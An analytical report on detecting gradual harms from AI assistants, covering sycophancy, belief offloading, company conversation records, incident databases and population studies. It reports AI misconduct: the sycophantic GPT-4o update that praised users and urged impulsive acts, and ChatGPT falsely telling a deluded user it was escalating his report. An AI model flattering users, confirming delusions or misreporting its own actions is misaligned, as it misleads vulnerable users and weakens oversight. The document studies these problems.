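The mathematics also assumes that users never talk to each other and never realise that the AI's opinion partly reflects their own. Real users can check facts, and models can learn from sources other than people's opinions. The decline of "delve" shows that people can notice and reverse a shared habit, although an odd word is easier to notice than a shared assumption.

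Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the variety of concepts in users' messages. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Variety tended to start falling when a new version arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the fall was statistically significant on only two of six measures. People may also ask about a narrower range of moral questions without changing their minds on any of them. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is too weak to show that lock-in is under way.

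### Belief offloading

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how one person might come to rely on an AI for beliefs. It sets three conditions: the person adopts a belief because of the AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an assistant to help word a message about a partner's behaviour. If the assistant only helps with the wording, the user has handed over a writing task. But if it adds that the partner was inconsiderate, and the user starts an argument because of this and goes on treating the partner as disrespectful, the user has offloaded a belief. The researchers contrast this with delegation, in which someone asks an AI to collect the arguments about a policy and then makes up their own mind.

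The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. Its conditions would also cover much ordinary learning, since people take most of their beliefs from teachers, doctors and newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames a claim the user would not have reached alone, rather than passing on a belief that someone else holds. Good teachers often generate or frame such claims too. More usefully, the paper suggests that people may end up unable to explain, in their own terms, what they believe and why.

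### When is a change of belief a harm?

Whoever decides which changes of belief are harmful gains some power over what other people think. That is a strong reason for caution, but without a standard it would be impossible to tell manipulation from education. The main candidates for a standard are accuracy, diversity and the ability to give reasons.

Accuracy is the obvious standard for factual questions, and by that standard AI has already done some good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Treating every change of mind caused by AI as harm would mean counting these corrections as harm too. Accuracy can't settle whether the death penalty is right or a basic income desirable, but it can still be applied to the claims an assistant makes when discussing such questions.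 Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 such claims without having to decide which political positions were right.

Preserving diversity of belief appeals to people who don't want anyone to judge which views are correct. But correcting an error reduces diversity, and flattery can increase it by driving people's beliefs apart. A regulator that aimed only to preserve diversity would have to discourage the correction of conspiracy beliefs and might welcome sycophancy.

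Researchers could test whether people can give reasons for their views, a measure that applies equally to supporters and opponents of any policy. They could take the assistant away, as they do when testing skills, and ask people to explain their view and the best objection to it. However, most people would struggle to explain the evidence for many true things they believe, such as that the Earth is billions of years old. A persuasive chatbot also supplies plenty of reasons, so someone it has misled might do well on the test.

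| Change | Accuracy | Diversity | Ability to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drops a conspiracy theory after seeing good evidence | Better | Lower | Probably better |
| Flattery convinces someone who was in the wrong that they were right | Worse | Unchanged or higher | Probably worse |
| False statistics win someone over to a policy | Worse | Depends on how common the view is | May seem better |
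| Millions accept a true claim only because an AI made it | Better | Lower | Little or no better |

No single standard gives sensible answers in every row. Accuracy should come first where the facts are well established. On questions of value, it is fairer to judge an assistant by how it changes minds than by which side gains. This means checking its claims and whether people can defend their new views without it. A fall in diversity is then a reason to investigate, like a surrogate marker whose link to harm is still unconfirmed. By these standards, a national shift in opinion towards basic income would not be a harm in itself, but a shift in either direction that depended on false figures about its cost would be.

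## What company records and incident reports reveal

Two warning systems for harm from AI assistants already exist. AI companies keep records of what users write, how they rate the answers and how often they come back. Outside the companies, public databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. Both have revealed serious problems, but mainly ones that were sudden or easy to recognise in a single conversation.

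### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

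The new version did well in every check except the least formal one:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide | Good |
| A/B test (a small group of users gets the new version) | Ratings, preferences and amount of use | Users liked it |
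| Hands-on trial by staff | How the model felt to use | Some found it slightly "off" |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that none of OpenAI's automated tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

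Staff on OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. But people in the A/B test had preferred its responses and were more likely to return every day, and OpenAI released it. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One had jokingly asked whether a soggy cereal café was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas food manufacturers had three years to stop most uses of PHOs.

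However, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. So a milder form of the same fault had already passed OpenAI's checks, and it stayed in use for months after the company knew about it.

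Users noticed the April version partly because it was so different from the previous day's version. Suppose instead that when users are in the wrong, a model sides with them 50% of the time, and that each of 20 small updates raises this rate by one percentage point. The company tests every new version against the last one, using 1,000 conversations for each. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 points, so each test has only about a 7% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, compared with 5% for an update that changes nothing. By the end, the model would side with such users 70% of the time. The company would easily detect this change by comparing the final version with the original, but probably not by comparing it with the previous one.

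Larger tests could detect one-point changes in sycophancy, but only if they measured it. The April A/B test measured how much people liked and used the model, and both had gone up, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

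OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy in its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results are good. These changes should help with sycophancy, but testing the model's answers cannot show whether its users are getting worse at arithmetic.

### From percentages to people

Before 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for distressed users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimate of how common such users were. OpenAI defined worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and estimated the percentage of each week's users who had such conversations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of these percentages into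 numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The last column applies the same percentages to the 1.2 billion users of September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

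Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The estimates are also very sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.10% of 800 million users are in crisis, and that an automated system detects 90% of them, or 720,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, that adds about 400,000 people, and the company would report a rate of 0.14%. If the false alarm rate rose to 0.10%, the reported rate would rise by more than a third, to 0.19%, even though the true number of people in crisis had not changed.

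A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the problem lasts. If the same 1.2 million people were unusually attached to ChatGPT every week, the total for a year would be 1.2 million, and that would suggest lasting dependence. If they were different people each week, the total would be about 62 million, but most of them might have got over it within days.

These figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In any group of 800 million people, some will be having a crisis in a given week, and some of them will tell a chatbot. To judge whether ChatGPT contributed, OpenAI would need to know how common such crises are among similar people who don't use it.

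OpenAI also estimated that a recent update had reduced its chatbot's unsatisfactory responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. This estimate doesn't measure whether users became less reliant. The clinicians who scored responses in the company's tests agreed with one another about which ones were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), included no new prevalence figures. OpenAI had warned that future figures might not be comparable with the first ones because its methods would change. Checking conversations one at a time can miss a request that looks harmless but is alarming given what the user wrote earlier, so ChatGPT can now draw on short "safety summaries" of previous conversations. In OpenAI's multi-conversation tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm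 cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others.

OpenAI can therefore follow a risk from one conversation to the next. So far it uses the summaries only for these acute dangers and keeps them for a limited time. Tracking emotional reliance this way would mean keeping notes on far more people for much longer, and many users would reasonably object.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

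The most detailed public study of a company's conversation records is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included Anthropic researchers. The team looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people "situationally disempowered", meaning that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

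They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince this person that the land is only degraded scrub. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. For actions, handing over many decisions in different areas of life counted as severe.

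The sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations.

When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every mild case as moderate would pass. Many of the study's results depend on distinguishing mild from moderate cases. The first model also wrongly discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

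The most common severe form was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

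The researchers also found signs that some people had already been affected. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had done something that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

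Anthropic normally keeps conversations only for a limited time, so to look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the releases cannot fully explain it. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects.

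The change may partly reflect a shift in who gives ratings. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include five worrying ones and 40 complaints about simple mistakes. If better models reduce the complaints to 15, the same five worrying conversations rise from 5% of the total to 6.7%. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out this kind of explanation.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This agrees with the experiments in which people preferred flattering answers, and helps explain why OpenAI's new reward signal went wrong. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their values, but the researchers identified those cases partly by users' regret. Users who were badly advised may be very satisfied, and may not complain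 until they realise they were misled.

### What conversation records leave out

Everyone in these records uses the product, so a company can only compare heavy users with light ones, and the two groups probably differed to begin with. The records also leave out most ambient exposure, meaning the effects of other people's use. For example, someone who receives a break-up message that Claude wrote may be more affected than the sender, but does not appear in the data as a user.

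Company records also lack later outcomes. If a lonely user stops writing to a chatbot, the company cannot tell whether that person has made friends, switched to a competitor or become too ill to use it. Sharma and colleagues could not follow people from one conversation to the next. A study of slow harm would have to connect years of use with medical records or test results. Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy but also destroys evidence such a study would need.

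Even OpenAI has difficulty reading its users' conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

Outsiders see only what a company publishes, an employee leaks or users hand over. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives aggregate data on how often people use ChatGPT and for what kinds of task, which helps estimate exposure but includes nothing about health or skill. A more revealing figure became public in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that an employee gave The New York Times an internal document that put the share of conversations seeking life advice at about 15%. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) adds that nearly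 half of these concerned relationships, which would be about 7% of all conversations. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their assistants can inflame personal conflicts with overconfident advice.

Donated conversations can reveal a lot about one person. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words exchanged between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for OpenAI to review, which may lead a user to believe he has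 filed a report when he hasn't.

Such donations come from people who know that something went wrong, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). Governments can also demand records, and Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) describes a subpoena from several American states.

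### How an incident gets into a database

Public incident databases don't need a company's cooperation. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public and groups reports of the same event. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*), and more than 1,600 incidents a year later. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger monitor that uses language models to find incidents in the international news and lists more than 17,000.

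An event therefore usually has to interest a journalist before it enters either database. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that this favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse harms. Journalists don't report that a student learned half as much algebra as she could have, and she probably doesn't know it herself.

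Even for harms that do make the news, a rising count is hard to interpret. The number of reports, N, is the product of three quantities:

N = E × h × r

E is the amount of use, h is the number of harms per use, and r is the share of harms that somebody reports. A hypothetical example shows how reports can double while the product becomes safer:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (E) | 100 million | 250 million | × 2.5 |
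| Harms per million conversations (h) | 10 | 5 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,250 | × 1.25 |
| Share reported (r) | 4% | 6.4% | × 1.6 |
| Reports (N) | 40 | 80 | × 2 |

The company could truthfully say that the risk per conversation had halved, and a critic could truthfully say that 250 more people had been harmed. The doubling in the database supports neither claim, because much of it comes from increased reporting. Reports may also fall while the harm grows if journalists lose interest in a subject.

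Incident databases can influence the media attention that later leads to new reports in them. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database said that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Mengesha's team used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and count cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two entries from 2024 each described one person's suicide. For 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations was between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, three described safety tests of chatbots, and three combined many cases, including one based on a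 statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all of the increase came from entries that did not describe individual cases. A company that publishes an estimate can therefore make its product look thousands of times more dangerous than that of a company that publishes nothing.

### Correcting the count

Both research teams borrow from epidemiology, where doctors also report cases late and incompletely. Mengesha and colleagues first ask how many harms of a certain kind occur in a given period among a defined group with a defined exposure. They then estimate the trends in harm and in exposure separately. They call a problem "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, "mitigating" if only exposure is rising, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but they face greater risk, and "receding" if neither trend is getting worse.

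Few companies publish the exposure data this requires, so analysts often have to combine partial sources, such as a census and a survey. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers recommend giving no answer. This sensible rule prevents people from mistaking missing data for safety, but it also means the method may give no answer for the harms people know least about.

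Dividing by exposure corrects only one of the distortions. In the example above, harm per conversation has fallen by 50%, but reports per million conversations fall by only 20%, from 0.40 to 0.32, because the rise in reporting hides the rest of the improvement. Mengesha and colleagues note that trends are more reliable than totals when biases are stable, but media interest in AI has not been stable.

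Abraham's team therefore also adjusted for media attention, using Google searches to measure public interest in deepfakes. This may overcorrect, since people also search more for a problem when it gets worse. Exposure was even harder to estimate. The researchers used the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, and assumed that this number lost half its value every two years.

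Incident reports often arrive late, which makes the most recent months look safer than they were. Among 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. Epidemiologists correct for such delays with "nowcasting", which estimates the final count from the reports received so far. If past experience suggests that 40% of a quarter's incidents have been reported by now, and the database contains 12, the estimate for the quarter is 12 / 0.4 = 30.

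Self-driving cars provided a good test because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based database with these records. They concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for judging risk, and recommended that a panel of experts use the models to place each kind of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated".

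Methods for analyzing incident reports suit harms such as a fraud or a collision, which have a date and a victim. Nowcasting uses past reporting delays to estimate how many reports of known kinds are still to come. It cannot account for harms that nobody will ever report, and it cannot measure a reporting delay for a gradual loss of skill, which has no specific date.

### Complaints on Reddit

People often describe problems online that would never reach a newspaper. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) was published in October by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified about 575,000 posts that described harms from AI or worries about it, then sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. The researchers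 left out comments on the posts because their data included only some of them.

The model worked without an existing list of harms, so it could form categories that experts had overlooked. Growing concerns included privacy breaches by AI agents, employers who adopted AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. That last complaint is relevant to emotional dependence and would rarely produce a news story.

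To check the filter, the researchers read 50 posts that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. About 70% of the accepted posts concerned AI harms, which would mean roughly 400,000 of all 575,000 accepted posts. They report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample. But the sample underrepresents rejected posts, which were about nine times as common as accepted ones in the full collection. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If the same proportion held for all 5.1 million rejected posts, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed post.

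The choice of forums could also distort trends. Rowe and colleagues selected those with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study. Some forums probably qualified because complaints were unusually common in those months, which would make complaints appear to have grown since 2025 even if the long-term level was steady. As the researchers acknowledge, Reddit users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. They present the posts as early warnings to investigate by other methods, which is a reasonable use.

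### What each system can catch

| Harm | Company records | Incident reports and social media |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in a model's behaviour | Visible within days | Visible within days on social media |
| Crisis during a conversation | Many cases, with false alarms | A few of the most serious cases |
| Sycophancy that grows slightly with each update | Visible if the company tests for it against a much older version | Unlikely to attract notice |
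| Emotional dependence | Signs in what users write, but not later effects | Personal accounts, especially when a product disappears |
| Loss of skill | Users delegate more, but what they can do alone is unknown | Mostly invisible |
| Converging beliefs | More similar messages, but not what people believe | Mostly invisible |

Outside reports are most useful for problems a company is not looking for. In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders learned that something was wrong with ChatGPT partly through strange emails from users, because the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Companies have the exposure figures that incident researchers are trying to reconstruct from surveys and bookmarks. If companies regularly published the number of conversations by subject and age group, researchers could at least use incident reports to calculate rates.

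Even with complete records, a company could not detect a small rise in a common illness, such as the rise in depression from 5% to 5.25% in the example at the start. It could accurately count the users who told its chatbot that they were depressed and still not know how many would have been depressed without the product.

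## Population studies that could find a small effect

Parikh and colleagues propose a detection system that would provide later health outcomes and a comparison with people who use AI little or not at all, both of which company records lack. Its methods come from the study of air pollution. Researchers would record AI use as routinely as they record diet or exercise, follow large cohorts for years, and use events that change exposure for some people but not others.

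### Measuring exposure

Parikh and colleagues distinguish between personal and ambient exposure to AI, much as air pollution researchers distinguish between the amount each resident breathes in and the pollution in a city's air. Personal exposure means using AI oneself, for example by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from AI that other people and institutions use. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, or may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm gave other patients priority.

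Researchers can study personal exposure by comparing individuals. Ambient exposure may be much the same for everyone in a place, so researchers have to compare places or periods, as in Rose's example of soft water.

Personal exposure has five dimensions in this scheme:

| Dimension | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the person has a device, a connection and the skill to use them |
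| Tool portfolio | Which AI systems the person uses, and through which channels |
| Intensity | How often and how long, and whether use is rising or falling |
| Purpose | Schoolwork, a job, health, emotional support or entertainment |
| Dependency | How much the person relies on AI, and how acceptable that is to people around them |

*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their symptoms of depression. But those who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. These associations were weak and may not be causal, but they show how opposite patterns can cancel out in an average.

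People also misjudge how much they use technology, so Parikh and colleagues suggest checking their answers against phone usage logs. Even random mistakes make an effect harder to detect. If a study has equal numbers of heavy and light users and puts 10% of each in the wrong group, a true difference of 1 point between them appears as 0.8, and the study needs about 1.6 times as many people to detect it.

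### The missing survey

In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues reported that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes. In the survey they analysed, 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but the survey could not show whether this affected their health.

Their claim needs a qualification, because *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a survey of 20,847 people from all 50 states. At least moderate depression affected 32.0% of those who used AI daily and 25.9% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences, the odds of depression at that level were about 30% higher among daily users. However, the participants had volunteered for internet panels, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the national population,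 so the sample may not be "representative" in the strict sense. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so depression may have led people to use AI more.

The same team then tried to establish whether AI use or depressive symptoms came first. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. In this method, researchers specify the trial they would run if they could, find people in existing data who fit each group, and adjust for recorded differences between the groups. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, people who used AI several times a week or more scored 0.18 points better than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse.

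HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports the researchers' conclusion that confounding may explain the earlier findings and that any effect across the population is likely to be modest. That is reasonable, but a modest effect could still be a serious, widespread harm. Scores in the team's larger survey had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so 0.59 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. Judging by the Facebook study described below, an effect of that size could mean roughly two more depressed people in every hundred. Only 16.3% of participants returned for the follow-up, and if frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to drop out, the study would have missed those cases.

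Several surveys of young people also make it hard to tell cause from effect. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports that, in a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, those who asked AI about health had 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression. In a nationally representative survey by Surgo Health and The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, 65% of young people who turned to AI for their mental health said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. People with nobody to confide in may be at greater risk of depression whether or not they use a chatbot.

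The AI Century Study is the closest thing to the missing cohort. The American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, announced it in March 2026. The study is meant to follow American children and their families for 100 years, with health among the outcomes. Gaya Dowling was appointed to lead it in October, when data collection had not yet begun. She previously directed the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a $500 million project that has followed nearly 12,000 young people for ten years.

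*HLTH26* (Landi, 2026) reports that Apple also launched a study in November and hopes to recruit 200,000 Americans to learn how people use health chatbots. Participants can ask a chatbot in the study's app their own health questions, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). To find out whether such chatbots affect health, researchers would also need a comparable group without access.

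### A study of chatbots and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression in teenagers.

| Part of the study | Proposal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 13 to 17, with no earlier diagnosis of depression | Some are already depressed but undiagnosed |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and phone logs | "Daily use" changes its meaning as products change |
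| Outcome | A score of at least 11 on a depression questionnaire for adolescents, or a clinical diagnosis | A high score may reflect a bad fortnight |
| Confounders | Earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships | Other differences go unrecorded |

The eligibility rule relies on diagnoses, but the outcome can come from a questionnaire. A boy who was already depressed but hadn't seen a doctor could therefore count as a new case. The researchers could largely prevent this by giving everyone the questionnaire at the start and excluding those who already score 11 or more.

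Mood and chatbot use may also affect each other, which is harder to deal with. Suppose a girl feels low in March, talks to a chatbot more in April and feels worse in May. If the researchers ignore her mood in March, they may blame the chatbot for a depression that was already developing. But if they also adjust for every later change in her mood, they may leave harm that the chatbot caused out of their estimate.

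One solution is to weight participants according to their history. Suppose that of 100 teenagers who felt low in March, 80 used a chatbot heavily in April and 20 did not. The researchers give each heavy user a weight of 100/80, or 1.25, and each of the others a weight of 100/20, or 5, so that both groups count as 100 people. They do the same for teenagers who felt fine in March, and repeat the procedure every month. In the weighted data, heavy use is then no more common among teenagers who had felt low than among those who had felt fine. The method can balance only what the researchers recorded, so an unreported family crisis could still distort the result.

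These studies would also have to account for what chatbot use replaced. An hour with a chatbot may harm a teenager if it replaces sleep, but may be harmless or helpful if it replaces scrolling through social media.

If 10% of teenagers who don't use chatbots heavily became depressed in a year, compared with 11% of those who do, a study would need about 14,750 people in each group to detect the difference, based on the formula used earlier. That is nearly 30,000 in all, well over twice the size of the ABCD Study.

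### Holdout groups and staggered launches

A company can avoid much of the confounding by randomly choosing who gets a new feature. Suppose it adds a memory of past conversations to its assistant but withholds it from a random 1% of users for two years. This holdout group should resemble the other users in everything except the feature. With 1.2 billion users, the group would contain 12 million people.

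A holdout can reveal changes that build up gradually, such as the rise in sycophancy in the earlier example. An A/B test can miss them because it is usually short and compares a new version with the last one.

However, the company would still need to learn about people's health or skills, for example by surveying a sample from both groups. It would also be withholding an improvement from some users, or leaving them on an older model with known faults, so they should at least have agreed to take part. Some would find the missing feature elsewhere. If half of the holdout group used a competitor's memory feature, the measured effect could fall by half, and the study would need about four times as many people. A holdout for one feature also can't measure the effect of using an assistant compared with not using one.

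Researchers can use a staggered launch to test a whole product without permanently denying it to anyone. An education authority might introduce a tutoring assistant in 400 schools over two years, in random order. The schools still waiting would be a fair comparison for those that already had it. But that comparison ends once everyone has the product. If a launch took six months and a harm takes five years to appear, researchers could compare only people with five years of exposure and people with five and a half.

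Bans and outages change how much people use AI assistants without researchers having to intervene. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Such an interruption could show what people struggle to do without an assistant. So could an outage of a few hours, especially since its timing is usually unrelated to users' health. Neither lasts long enough to show whether years of use cause depression.

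A lasting age limit would be more informative. If a country barred under-18s from companion chatbots, researchers could compare people just below and just above that age, who are otherwise much alike. But some teenagers would lie about their age, and turning 18 may bring other changes, such as leaving school.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best precedent for studying a staggered launch is a study of Facebook, which started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

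They compared how mental health changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how it changed over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. The following figures are invented to show the method, which is called difference-in-differences:

| Colleges | Students with poor mental health, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Facebook | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| Still waiting | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

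The estimated effect is 4 − 2, or 2 percentage points. Like the study of New York's trans fat bans, this comparison removes stable differences between the groups and influences that affected both equally. But it assumes that without Facebook, both groups would have changed by the same number of points.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this is equivalent to the number of depressed students rising from 25 to 27 per hundred, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The harm appeared to grow with exposure over periods of up to two and a half years. Much of it may have come from students comparing their social lives unfavourably with their peers'.

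The researchers could look for such a small effect years later because, like the nurses' cohort, the survey was already running.

Eckles (2023), who had previously worked for Facebook, praised the general approach in *thefacebook and mental health trends* but doubted the result. Facebook began with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. Eckles questioned whether the mental health of such different students would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

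In the invented figures, the waiting colleges went from 20% to 22%, a rise of one-tenth. If the other colleges would also have risen by one-tenth without Facebook, they would have gone from 30% to 33%. Facebook would then account for only 1 point of their 4-point rise, half the original estimate.

The result also depended on including both the first and last groups of colleges. Without the first group, the estimate fell to 0.059 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. That interval includes both zero and the original estimate, so this weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could understate the average effect, because its students had been exposed longest and may have been more vulnerable. They may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether the colleges were comparable.

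Even if the estimate is right, it describes an early version of Facebook without a news feed, so it can't settle whether today's social media harm teenagers. Randomised trials have not settled this either. Perlis and colleagues cite two that found very small benefits from a break from social media, and a meta-analysis that found no benefit from abstinence.

More than twenty years after Facebook's launch, researchers still disagree about what to measure. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) argues that earlier work focused too much on total screen time, and instead follows patterns of addictive use over several years. It may also take more than twenty years for one well-designed study to settle the effects of chatbots.

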